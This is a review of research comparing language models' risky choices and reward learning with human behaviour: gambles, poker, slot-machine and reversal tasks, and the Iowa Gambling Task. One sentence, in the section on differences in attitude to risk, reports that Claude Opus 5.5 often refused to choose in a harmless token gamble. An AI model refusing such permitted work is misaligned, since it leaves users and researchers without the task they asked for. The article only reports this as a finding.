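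The models formed two groups. The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations between 0.86 and 1 with the imaginary player. The conversational models GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 all had correlations below 0.5. Models in the same group made very similar choices even when they came from different companies.

Neither the conversational models nor the reasoning models chose much like people, though the conversational models came closer. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42. People's choices had a correlation of 0.14 with expected value, well below the 0.48 in Liu and colleagues' data, probably because Ge and colleagues picked gambles on which people tend not to follow expected value. Their study therefore makes people and reasoning models look more different than they would on ordinary gambles. It also used only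 three pairs of gambles, so the exact correlations could change a good deal with different gambles.

Conversational models often changed their choice when the researchers swapped the order of the options or turned gains into losses, while reasoning models rarely did. People were closer to the reasoning models in both respects, even though responding differently to gains and losses is one of the best-known human biases.

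Averaging may have made people look more consistent than they were. Ge and colleagues treated all 360 participants as a single group, so opposite changes by different people would cancel out. If a group splits evenly between the two options for both gains and losses, it gets a perfect consistency score even if every member switched options. People's choices were more evenly divided than any model's, so this effect could be large.

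Asking for an explanation also changed the conversational models' choices. Asking for one sentence usually brought them closer to expected value, but asking for a mathematical explanation often helped less. More than half of the reasoning models were stable whatever the researchers asked for. The prompt asked for the choice "plus" an explanation, so a model could name its option first, in which case the mathematics came too late to improve the choice. Ge and colleagues did not test whether the order mattered.

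### Histories instead of odds

For other questions, Ge and colleagues replaced the odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option, and they call the resulting change in choices the description-history gap. Among the leading commercial models, the reasoning models' choices changed only moderately, with Gemini 2.5 Pro's changing more than those of GPT-5.1 or DeepSeek-R1. The conversational models' choices moved much further from expected value. Nearly all the open models, whose weights anyone can download, had large gaps, even those trained to reason, so a small gap is specific to the strongest reasoning models.

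Some change is reasonable, because a short history can be misleading. In the third pair, the 20% chance of 4 is better than the 10% chance of 7. But when each option's history contains 20 payoffs, the worse option has the higher average by luck about 41% of the time. In those cases, a player who averaged the payoffs perfectly would choose differently from one who had read the odds.

People's choices came closer to expected value when they saw histories, while the models' choices moved away from it. The conversational models still resembled people more closely with histories than with stated odds. One likely reason is that both became harder to predict. When Ge and colleagues fitted prospect theory to the choices, these models' choices matched their fitted preferences about as loosely as those of the group of people did.

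The fits also suggest that rare outcomes play different roles in the two gaps. In prospect theory's weighting formula, an exponent of 1 means no distortion, and a lower exponent means that small probabilities get too much weight. For people, the exponent rose from 0.79 with stated odds to 0.92 with histories, so the overweighting nearly disappeared. For DeepSeek-Chat, it fell from 0.82 to 0.72. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also overweighted small probabilities more with histories than with stated odds, while Claude Haiku 4.5 changed in the same direction as people. However, these estimates are fragile, because another version of the theory fitted people's choices about as well with very different values.

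The causes are probably different too. In the usual human experiment, people draw the outcomes themselves and may stop before they see a rare one. In seven draws, a prize with a 10% chance per draw fails to appear 48% of the time. Ge and colleagues gave both people and models a complete list, so stopping early can't explain their results, and neither group had to remember the payoffs.

Even the longer lists filled only a small part of the models' context windows, so the models did not run out of space for the text. Many models came closer to expected value with 100 payoffs than with 20, even though a longer list is harder to add up, so trouble with arithmetic is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The gap in models therefore differs from the human gap in direction and probably in cause, and nobody has yet shown exactly what produces it.

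### Why reasoning models follow expected value

Ge and colleagues attribute the split between the two groups mainly to training in mathematical reasoning. Their best evidence comes from pairs of closely related open models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose like a conversational model, while the version trained for mathematics chose like a reasoning model. A larger Qwen pair and Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, showed the same difference.

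Olmo 3's developers also released copies saved at several points during post-training. The reasoning version's choices between stated gambles already followed expected value closely after the first stage, which trained it on example answers. Later stages, which used preferences between answers and then rewards for correct answers, made no consistent difference.

But the history of the conversational Olmo complicates the explanation. Its developers started with a copy of the reasoning model that had completed the first stage of reasoning training, then trained it on different examples. The resulting model chose like other conversational models and did not follow expected value reliably. Whether a model has learned to work out an answer or give one straight away may matter more than whether it has ever been trained on mathematics.

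In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered OpenAI models an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and looked for the sure amount that the models treated as equivalent to the gamble. The sure amounts rose in whole tokens, so a player who maximized expected value and took the sure option in a tie would score 9.5. The full-size GPT-4.1 scored 7.57, GPT-5.1 scored 9.29 and GPT-5.6 scored 9.49.

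The older models came closer to expected value when they were prompted to reason or shown all the sure amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that newer models are steadier because they increasingly calculate expected value, and a calculation gives the same answer however the question is worded. The OpenAI models in this comparison did no extended reasoning, so a model no longer needs it to follow expected value on a gamble this simple.

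### Differences in attitude to risk

Language models take different risks from one another, which they would not do if they all calculated expected value. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play no-limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which players bet without seeing each other's cards. The researchers measured how often each model chose to enter a hand and how often it raised the bet before the shared cards appeared. Each model played 30 sessions of 100 hands against copies of itself, then 30 more against the other five models.

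When each model played against copies of itself, GPT-5.4 entered about 45% of hands, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro entered between 18% and 23%. These differences were larger than the variation between sessions of the same model. Four models played much the same way at the mixed tables, but GPT-5.4, the boldest, and Gemini, the most cautious, became more extreme.

Rong and colleagues then raised the compulsory bets from 10 chips to 200 in three steps, while each player still started with 1,000. The last two columns show the average change per step, in percentage points.

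| Model | Hands won at mixed tables | Change in hands entered | Change in hands raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 30.8% | −2.3 | −3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.2% | −4.8 | −3.1 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 18.7% | −4.7 | −2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.9% | −3.9 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12.1% | −2.2 | −0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.1% | +0.3 | −0.1 |

Most models became more cautious, but Gemini hardly reacted. GPT-5.4 mainly cut back on raising. Most models also entered fewer hands when they alone had fewer chips.

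Poker is an imperfect test of attitude to risk. A model may fold because it is risk-averse or because it misjudges its cards, and larger compulsory bets also change which hands are worth playing. A model that wins more hands does not always win more chips. The study shows that models have stable patterns of play in a risky game, but since no people took part, it can't show which model played most like a person.

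A better design separates how risky a model thinks a situation is from how much risk it accepts. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) does this by asking models to assess the risk before they act. The models fly a drone through wind and obstacles, decide how urgently patients need care, and manage investments.

Researchers at the University of Florida used similar tasks and found that models that took more risks in one task tended to take more in the others, according to the university's article *AI with attitude?* (2026). Training on human feedback significantly changed the models' attitudes toward risk. Human experts who read records of the decisions without knowing which model had made them often misjudged how risky that model was.

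Most of the newest models differ less from one another on stated gambles. In Mikaelson and colleagues' token game, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 stayed close to expected value through dozens of changes in wording. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and less consistent. The sure amount it treated as equal to the gamble varied by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the offers together or separately. Its successor, Opus 5.5, was even more cautious and often refused to choose. Newer models are therefore not all moving toward expected value, and how boldly a model plays poker may do little to predict its choices when it knows the odds.

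### The human habits that remain

Many people become more cautious as the stakes rise, and so do some of the newest models. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models even chances of a low and a high payoff, with average payoffs ranging from $10 to $10 million. At the top, the gamble paid $5 million or $15 million. Claude Sonnet 5 treated it as equal to about $7.6 million for certain, and GPT-5.6 Sol as equal to about $9.2 million. At the lowest stakes, Sonnet 5 gave up about 10% of the expected value to avoid the risk, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave up nothing. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also grew more cautious, but the smaller Qwen3-8B and the older Llama 4 Maverick did not.

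This isn't necessarily a mistake, since an extra $5 million matters less to someone who already has $5 million. The models may have picked up the pattern from human writing, or post-training may have taught them to be careful when a lot is at stake. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Five of the nine models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested were also more cautious when they played for a person than for themselves. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, valued the 20-token gamble at 9.60 tokens for itself and at 7.76 for a human. GPT-5.6 Sol was equally cautious in both cases. People, too, are often more careful with other people's money than with their own.

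Framing effects are strongest in conversational models, which respond to the difference between gains and losses even more than people do. These effects have almost disappeared in the leading reasoning models. Weak evidence suggests that some conversational models still overweight small probabilities, especially when they see histories. It is unclear whether the newest models still do, because Mikaelson and colleagues used only gambles with even chances.

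Loss aversion in the strict sense also remains untested in these models. Testing it requires gambles with both a possible gain and a possible loss, like Tversky and Kahneman's coin toss. Each of Ge and colleagues' gambles offered only gains or only losses, and Mikaelson and colleagues' gambles had no losses.

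## Learning from wins and losses, 2024 to 2026

When the odds aren't stated, a player has to revise its view of an option after each result. Like people, models from 2023 and 2024 learned more from good news than from bad, and they judged a payoff relative to what the alternative had paid. Unlike people, several newer models tend to stick with the same option after a loss.

### More weight on good news

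For *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024), Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues had Claude 1.3, an early model from Anthropic, play slot machines in four imaginary casinos. Each casino had two machines, which paid 50 cents or nothing. In two casinos, one machine paid 75% of the time and the other 25%, while in the other two both machines paid equally often. The model visited each casino 24 times and saw only the payoff of the machine it chose.

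Schubert and colleagues then fitted a rule in which a machine's estimated value moves towards each payoff by a fraction of the gap, as in the earlier bandit rule, except that the fraction, called the learning rate, does not shrink with experience. They fitted one rate for payoffs above the estimate, 0.87, and another for payoffs below it, 0.10. If a machine's estimated value is $0.25, a single win raises it to about $0.47, and it then takes six losses in a row to bring it back below $0.25. People show the same bias less strongly.

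When the model was also shown what the machine it hadn't chosen would have paid, it learned more from bad news about that machine than from good news. For both machines, it gave more weight to results that supported its choice, which psychologists call confirmation bias. The bias disappeared when the prompt said that someone else had played a machine, and a single learning rate for good and bad news then fitted best. People behave similarly in all these conditions.

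Schubert and colleagues also trained small neural networks purely to earn rewards in such games. The networks did better than both Claude and people, and they developed the same biases. Confirmation bias can therefore be a good strategy when the odds are fixed, because a player who has found the better machine should keep playing it after an occasional loss.

Perseveration, or repeating a choice out of habit, could be a simpler explanation for all of these results. The fitted rule had no term for it. A player with this habit would seem to ignore its own losses, but it would have no reason to repeat someone else's choices. Schubert and colleagues accept that some other process might have produced the fitted rates.

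### Judging a payoff by its neighbour

In *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) used eight slot machines in four fixed pairs. The average payoffs were $15 and $18 in the first pair, $21 and $24 in the second, $27 and $30 in the third, and $33 and $36 in the fourth. The model chose from each pair five times and saw both payoffs every time. It then chose between machines from different pairs, with the full record still in the prompt.

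The revealing choice is between the $18 machine, which was the better of its pair, and the $21 machine, which was the worse of its pair. People often choose the $18 machine. The table gives the share of 30 games in which each of two models correctly chose the $21 machine.

| How the prompt presented the task | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Both payoffs from a round on one line | 17% | 50% |
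| The same, stating how much more or less each machine paid | 3% | 13% |
| Each payoff on its own line, without round numbers | 87% | 50% |
| Model first estimates what each machine would pay | 97% | 80% |

Asking for an estimate almost removed the bias in GPT-4 Turbo, but a similar request only reduces it in people. Habit can't explain these results, because the record did not show which machines the model had chosen.

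Hayes and colleagues extended the work to four models and five games in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024). Their rule gives a payoff the value

(1 − w) × absolute value + w × relative value

The absolute value scales the payoff from 0 to 1 over the range of all payoffs so far. The relative value uses only that round's payoffs, so with two machines it is 1 for the higher payoff and 0 for the lower. The fitted w averaged 0.13 when the prompt gave a plain list of payoffs and 0.26 when the prompt included comparisons between them.

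A weight of 0.13 is enough to reverse the choice above. If every machine always paid its average, the absolute values would be 0.14 for the $18 machine and 0.29 for the $21 machine. With the relative part included, the totals are 0.254 and 0.249, so the $18 machine scores slightly higher.

Comparing payoffs in the prompt raised the models' accuracy from 75% to 82% on familiar pairs but lowered it from 77% to 73% on new pairs. With these comparisons, the base model Gemma 7B also favoured relatively better machines, choosing them 91% of the time, against 62.5% for a perfect player. With a plain list, it chose them 61% of the time, which shows no bias. The effect therefore does not require post-training, but it may require a prompt that compares payoffs.

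All these models are obsolete. Hayes and colleagues did not test a reasoning model, which would probably work out the average payoffs without being told to and so avoid the mistake.

### When the better option changes

In a reversal-learning task, the better option becomes the worse one without warning. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave such a task to DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*. In each of 250 rounds, the model chose planet E or planet V and won or lost 100 gold coins.

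The game had three hidden states. In one, planet E won 80% of the time and planet V 20%. In another, the odds were reversed, and in the third, both planets won half the time. The state changed after 16 rounds, or sooner if the player had picked the target planet, normally the better one, in at least seven of the last ten. The states always came in the same order on the fixed schedule, while either of the other two could come next on the random schedule. The model was told in the prompt that the better planet might change several times, and it had to answer with a single letter.

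*Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* (Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues, 2023) reports the online experiment that the human values come from. People chose between a circle and a square under the same rules for small cash bonuses. The researchers analysed 47 people who took the test twice, five weeks apart. They left out anyone who chose the better shape less than 55% of the time, which makes the human standard a little higher than it would be for people in general.

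| Player | Schedule | Switched after a loss | Rounds spent on the old best option | Wins in 250 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 3.5% | 19.6 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 3.8% | 27.4 | 118 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Fixed | 23.5% | 7.2 | 126 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Random | 21.0% | 10.1 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 24.1% | 7.3 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 20.9% | 10.9 | 131 |
| People | One set of values | 49.5% | 2.9 | 137 |

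All three models repeated their choice after more than 93% of wins, as did the people in Zid and colleagues' card experiment. The models differed from people in their response to losses, and DeepSeek differed much more than the other two. Zid and colleagues' participants switched after about two in five losses, and Schaaf and colleagues' participants switched after about half.

The count of rounds spent on the old best option is less reliable. A state lasted at most 16 rounds, so DeepSeek's averages of 20 and 27 must include rounds after the game had changed again, possibly back in favour of the planet it was still choosing. On the random schedule, Wang and colleagues' definition of the count also includes cases where the same planet became the better one again after the even state, so staying with it was correct.

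Wang and colleagues fitted separate learning rates for wins and losses, as Schubert and colleagues had done. On the fixed schedule, DeepSeek's rates were 0.42 for wins and 0.03 for losses, a strong bias toward wins like Claude 1.3's. GPT-5.2 had a weaker bias, with rates of 0.20 and 0.12, and Gemini had none, with 0.25 and 0.26. The fits suggest that Gemini rarely switched because it very consistently chose the planet with the higher estimate, even when the two were nearly level. People had much higher rates, 0.94 and 0.76, and chose less predictably.

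A second version of the rule also updates the value of the planet the player did not choose, in the opposite direction. Gemini and GPT-5.2 did this about twice as strongly as people, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it makes them rigid by suppressing the alternative. But *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour* points out that such updating is sensible when only one of two options can be best, and that it speeds up adjustment after a change. Also, when Schaaf and colleagues simulated players of this task whose true strength of updating they knew, the fitted strength was almost unrelated to it. The counts of staying and switching are therefore more reliable evidence than this part of the fit.

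### A small preference that hardens

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), by the same three researchers, tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 on a simpler game. The model chose between planet X and planet Y in each of 100 rounds, and the odds of a reward never changed. In one version, both planets gave a reward 25% of the time. People in an earlier experiment split their choices almost evenly, 49% to 51%.

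The models nearly always started with X, the planet listed first in the prompt, and rarely changed planets afterwards. At temperature zero, DeepSeek and Gemini switched after 3% of losses and GPT-4.1 after 9%. In at least 90% of its games, each model chose one planet at least 80% of the time.

At temperature 1 and a narrow sampling setting, DeepSeek chose planet X almost every time in some games and planet Y almost every time in others. An average across games can hide this completely, because DeepSeek chose each planet 50% of the time overall, just as people did. But the share of its choices that went to planet X varied between games with a standard deviation of 45 percentage points, close to the maximum of 50, compared with 18 for people.

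Sticking to one planet did not reduce the model's winnings, because both planets were equally good, but the model could only have found that out by trying both. In the other version, X gave gold 75% of the time and Y 25%. At temperature zero, the models chose X in at least 95% of rounds and found gold in about 73 or 74 of 100 at best. Part of this success came from their habit of starting with X, which was the better planet in every game, so they chose correctly before they had learned anything.

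Raising the temperature to 2 made the models switch more, but it did not make them much better at responding to losses. When both planets were equal, DeepSeek still stayed after about 85% of losses. Gemini changed the most. In the unequal game, it switched after 51% of losses, about the same rate as people in the reversal task, but also after 32% of wins. Its share of choices on the better planet fell from 98% to 65%, and its successful rounds fell from 74 to 50. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to invalid answers, but only about 2% of answers were invalid, so most of it must have come from picking the worse planet.

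Under their fitted rule, the models learn slowly and almost always choose the option with the highest estimated value. The parameter for how closely the models follow their estimates reached the highest value the researchers allowed, so its true size is unknown. The rule also had no term for the tendency to repeat earlier choices, which Wang and colleagues propose adding in future work. Without that term, a model that simply repeats its choices would appear to follow its estimates closely even if it had hardly estimated anything.

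### The Iowa Gambling Task

The Iowa Gambling Task, which psychologists introduced in 1994 to study patients with brain damage, has four decks of cards. Two decks pay large gains but have larger losses, so they lose the player money over time. The other two pay smaller gains but make money over time. The player has to discover which decks are better by drawing cards.

*Value Sensitivity and Outcome Integration* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,763 Chinese undergraduates with DeepSeek-V3 and two GLM models. Each model simulated 48 participants, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers replaced the usual deck names with random letters because the models' training data probably included descriptions of the task.

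They fitted a rule from *Sequential exploration in the Iowa gambling task* (Ligneul, 2019). For each deck, the rule adds a value score V, which tracks money, to an exploration score E, which tracks how long the player has gone without choosing that deck.

| | Deck just chosen | Other decks |
|---|---|---|
| Value score | V becomes dV + gain^s − loss^s | V becomes dV |
| Exploration score | E becomes 0 | E becomes E + a(q − E) |

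The exponent s is the sensitivity to amounts of money. The number d, between 0 and 1, sets how long past results count. With d at 0.9, a result from ten draws ago still has 35% of its original weight, while with d at 0.5 it has 0.1%. The exploration score moves towards q at a speed set by a. If q is positive, a deck becomes more attractive the longer it goes unchosen, regardless of what it paid. This is a form of directed exploration, though it responds to the time since the last draw and not to uncertainty about the payoff. The final parameter, consistency, sets how closely choices follow the total.

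Ligneul found signs of such exploration in 504 people. They drew from all four decks in four consecutive draws 11.1% of the time, compared with 6.0% when he shuffled the order of each person's choices. The pattern was most common in the first 20 to 30 draws.

DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-Zero-Preview won more than the students as a whole and about as much as the best 48 students. The models were as sensitive to money as those top students, and their choices were more consistent than either group's. People gave more weight to older results than the models did. The exploration parameters also differed, but how they differed depended on whether the researchers compared the models with all the students or only with the best. The scores leave out some failures because Zhang, Hou and colleagues excluded both GLM models' games without step-by-step reasoning, in which the models repeated the same patterns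 and did not adapt.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, ran a version of the task with five other models and 120 people. All five models scored higher and were more consistent than the people. But they fitted a different rule and concluded that the models relied more on the accumulated past than people did, the opposite of the later finding. The claim about memory may therefore depend on which models are tested or which rule is fitted. The models were more consistent than people in both studies.

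People in Li and colleagues' experiment eventually divided their draws about equally between the two good decks. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the deck with rarer losses, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 preferred the one with smaller, more frequent losses. Both decks earned the same on average, so neither preference lowered expected earnings.

### When staying is sensible

If the odds are fixed, a player who has found the better option should ignore most losses. Suppose that in the game where the two planets give wins 75% and 25% of the time, a player always stays after a win and switches after a fixed share of losses. Whatever that share is, the player will spend only three quarters of the rounds on the better planet in the long run, because a loss is three times as likely on the worse one. The player will win 62.5% of rounds, while one who settles on the better planet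 will win 75%. Switching after losses as often as people do in a reversal task would therefore be a mistake in this game.

In a changing game, a loss may be bad luck or a sign of change. Ignoring the even state, if a player of the reversal task is 90% sure that E is the better planet, they should be 69% sure after one loss on E and 36% sure after two. The player should therefore usually stay after the first loss and switch after the second. By that standard, people may have switched too readily, while the switching rates of 21% to 24% for Gemini and GPT-5.2 are not obviously wrong. DeepSeek's rate of about 4% is far too low.

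A player who flipped a coin every round would win 125 of the 250 rounds on average, because the two planets' chances of winning always add up to 100%. On the fixed schedule, people won 137 rounds, Gemini did no better than the coin flipper, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse, and DeepSeek won only 84. A player who stayed on one planet throughout would have won about 100 or more, so switching too rarely can't fully explain DeepSeek's score, and it must also have switched at bad moments.

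All three models did better on the random schedule, where Gemini almost equalled people. Much of the improvement probably arose because staying with the same planet works better on that schedule. The same planet returns as the better one a quarter of the time, whereas on the fixed schedule each new better planet is different from the last. Wang and colleagues regard the random schedule as more volatile and infer that models commit more firmly when the world is less predictable. The evidence for this is weak, because the models' rate of switching after a loss hardly differed between schedules.

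Models seem to adapt better when a loss always means the choice was wrong, as people do. In *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025), the correct option was always rewarded and the other never was. When the two switched, people typically made one error before recovering. Li and colleagues gave their models a card-sorting game with feedback that is always accurate. The player must discover whether to match cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without notice after eight correct answers in a row. Four of the five models did better than people, and DeepSeek-R1 equalled them.

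Those four models made more errors by applying the old rule than by answering at random, while people did the reverse. This does not necessarily show that the models are rigid, because even a perfect player must apply the old rule once after each change to find out that the rule has changed. If a player makes few random errors, most of its errors will therefore come from applying the old rule.

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) also describes sessions in which models, like people, recovered after a single error when the context changed. The researchers selected these sessions for their quick recovery, so they don't show how often models adapt this fast. Models can also err by switching too often. In an example from *Reflection-Bench* (2024), GPT-4o kept switching after every loss and missed the overall pattern in the rewards.

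A player who sticks with a strategy that works can miss a better one, even when the game doesn't change. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) has agents built on language models learn unfamiliar games over repeated attempts. The agents more often reused strategies that had worked before, while people tried more varied ones. The best human player reached a higher top score than any agent.

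## Exploration once models could reason at length, 2025

GPT-3 showed no directed exploration, but it also answered without any reasoning. By 2025 researchers could measure the effect of reasoning by switching it on and off in the same model. Reasoning made a large difference in a simple two-machine game, where some models that reasoned explored more than people. In a longer game with drifting payoffs, the best models scored about as well as people but still showed no clear sign of directed exploration.

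### Two slot-machine games

Zhang and colleagues compared people, six language models and three algorithms on two bandit games. They took the human choices from earlier experiments and gave the models the same games as text.

The simple game has two machines and lasts ten rounds. Each machine has a fixed average payoff, drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 10 points, which means many machines lose points on average. Individual payoffs vary around that average with a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. The 45 participants each played 20 games online for a flat $1.50, with new machines in every game. According to *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, the difference in uncertainty between the machines drove people's directed exploration in this experiment, and the total uncertainty drove their random exploration.

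The drifting game has four machines and lasts 300 rounds. The machines' average payouts start at 20, 40, 60 and 80 points. After every round, each average moves 1.64% of the way back towards 50 and then shifts up or down at random. The human choices came from the 31 men in Chakroun and colleagues' experiment, who earned 5 cents per 100 points on top of a fixed fee. They picked the best machine about half the time by the fifth round and about two thirds of the time over the whole game.

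Three of the six models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, were ordinary assistants that either answered immediately or wrote out their reasoning first. OpenAI's o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were models with adjustable reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 always reasons. Each version played 300 simple games and 15 drifting ones.

### Tracking a payoff that drifts

To measure directed exploration, researchers need to know how uncertain the player should be about each machine in every round. Zhang and colleagues calculated this with a Kalman filter, a standard method for following a changing quantity through noisy measurements. For each machine it keeps an estimated value Q and an uncertainty S. After a reward, it updates the chosen machine:

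K = S² / (S² + v)

new Q = Q + K × (reward − Q)

new S² = (1 − K) × S²

Here v is the variance of single payoffs, and K, the Kalman gain, is the fraction of the surprise that goes into the new estimate. The filter then allows for drift in every machine, chosen or not:

next Q = 0.9836 × Q + 0.0164 × 50

next S² = 0.9836² × S² + d

The last term, d, is the variance of the random shift. Zhang and colleagues give v as 4 and d as 2.8. The last line in their paper has S where the standard filter has S², which looks like a misprint.

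Suppose two machines each have an estimate of 60 and an uncertainty of 4, and the player chooses the first and receives 70 points. K is 16 / (16 + 4), or 0.8, so the estimate rises to 68 and S² falls from 16 to 3.2. After the drift step, the first machine has an estimate of 67.7 and an uncertainty of 2.4. The second has an estimate of 59.8, and its uncertainty has grown to 4.3.

*Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) describes the same filter for a game without the pull towards a long-run average, where the variance of an ignored machine grows by the same amount every round without limit. In the drifting game, the pull towards 50 slows this growth. A machine that the player chooses every round settles at an uncertainty of about 2.2, one ignored for 50 rounds reaches about 8.4, and none can go above 9.3. In the simple game nothing drifts, so uncertainty can only fall.

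### Fitting the choice rule

The choice rule uses the sharpness b, the uncertainty bonus f and the repetition bonus r to turn these estimates into a probability of choosing each machine. Fitting the rule means finding the values of b, f and r that make the player's actual choices most likely. Zhang and colleagues fitted all players of one kind together, assuming that their individual values form a bell curve around a group average. This makes the fitted values more stable for players whose own choices provide little information about b, f and r.

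As a check, they simulated 100 players who followed the rule with values like those of people. The true average of f was 0.88 and the fit returned 0.87, so the method works for players who follow the rule and resemble people. The check did not cover the strongly negative bonuses that the fit later gave for the models.

### Reasoning and the simple game

The table gives the average uncertainty bonus f for each model. People averaged 1.08 in the simple game and 0.88 in the drifting one.

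| Model | Simple game, little or no reasoning | Simple game, reasoning | Drifting game, little or no reasoning | Drifting game, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −0.26 | 0.11 | −7.98 | −10.46 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.11 | 1.67 | −6.06 | −2.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.22 | 2.55 | −4.42 | −3.46 |
| o3-mini | 1.20 | 2.56 | −6.56 | −4.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.36 | 1.10 | −4.19 | −2.93 |
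| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 3.61 | – | −2.46 |

In the simple game, the three assistants showed no directed exploration when they answered immediately. Thinking out loud raised the bonus above the human average in two of them and hardly changed it in GPT-4o mini. With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched people almost exactly. The bonus for o3-mini was near the human average at low reasoning effort and more than doubled at high effort.

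For example, after a player tries machine A in the first round, the uncertainty about A falls to 3, while B's is still 10. With people's average values, the player is equally likely to stay with A or try B in the second round if A gave about 7 points. With DeepSeek-R1's values, the two choices are equally likely only if A gave about 23 points, which happens in fewer than 2% of games, so DeepSeek-R1 would nearly always try B next.

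Reasoning also raised b in all five comparisons, indicating less random exploration. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, b rose from 0.15 to 0.45, close to the human average of 0.44.

People varied a good deal around the human average. The fitted bell curve implies that about one person in ten has a negative bonus in the simple game, and that hardly anyone has one as large as DeepSeek-R1's. Repeated runs of the same model varied much less.

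Zhang and colleagues also fitted a second rule, which uses the difference between the two uncertainties and their total. It predicted the reasoning models' choices better than the first rule did. Under this rule too, directed exploration increased with reasoning in all five comparisons, so the increase doesn't depend on using the first rule.

It may still come from something simpler than weighing uncertainty in every round. In a 300-round version of the simple game, the researchers simulated a player who tries each machine once, then always takes the one with the better record. This player never considers uncertainty after the second round, yet its fitted bonus was 3.25 and its repetition bonus was also large. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini at high effort have the same combination.

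A third rule measures only how quickly random variation in the choices shrinks with experience. By that measure o3-mini explored too little, although its uncertainty bonus under the first rule was larger than people's. Both results would fit a model that checks each machine once and then settles on one.

Exploring did not reduce regret in games this short. DeepSeek-V3 had an average regret of 10.9 points when it answered immediately and 16.6 when it wrote out its reasoning first, compared with 11.3 for people. When games with the same two machines lasted 300 rounds, players had more time to use what they had learned, and models with more reasoning did better. Their regret came close to that of the upper confidence bound algorithm.

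### The drifting game

In the drifting game, the fitted bonus was negative for every model, with or without reasoning. Reasoning raised it in four of the five comparisons but never above −2.4.

Suppose a player estimates that two machines pay equally well but has chosen only one of them for the past 50 rounds. With people's average parameter values, the uncertainty bonus for the neglected machine almost exactly cancels the repetition bonus for the current one, so a person is about equally likely to choose either. With DeepSeek-R1's values, the model is only about a sixth as likely to choose the neglected machine as the current one.

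By the same fit, all the models explored more randomly than people, with b between 0.04 and 0.14, compared with 0.17 for people. Thinking out loud made GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 more random here, the opposite of its effect in the simple game.

People and models also differed in when they explored. People chose the machine with the best record at a fairly steady rate. The models' rate, like that of the upper confidence bound algorithm, rose to a peak at around round 50 and then fell. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models, like the algorithm, begin by treating the payoffs as fixed and commit too early. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it mentioned "uncertain rewards over time" without saying that the averages would drift.

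### Equal regret from different play

Reasoning greatly reduced regret in the drifting game. People had an average regret of 1,509 points and chose the machine with the best record 77% of the time.

| Model | Regret, little or no reasoning | Regret, reasoning | Choices of the best record, little or no reasoning | Choices of the best record, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3,599 | 2,473 | 65% | 70% |
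| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3,686 | 1,504 | 66% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3,089 | 1,678 | 70% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 3,064 | 1,804 | 71% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,551 | 1,551 | 76% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 1,532 | – | 84% |

With only 15 games per model, the differences between people and the best few models could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1's average has a standard error of 247 points. Some of the regret is unavoidable, because the researchers measured it against the highest payoff any machine would have given in that round, luck included.

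Players can get the same score with different strategies. Suppose machine A always gives 60 points, while machine B gives 50 for the first 50 rounds and 70 afterwards. One player tries B every tenth round and discovers the change in round 60. Compared with always choosing the better machine, this player loses 10 points in each of the five early tries and in each of rounds 51 to 59, for a total of 140. Another player never checks B on purpose but happens to try it in round 65, after losing 10 points in each of the 14 rounds since the change. That player also loses 140 points.

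People in the drifting game were somewhat like the first player. They chose the machine with the best record less often than the reasoning models did, which lost them points when the record was still accurate and gained them points when it was out of date.

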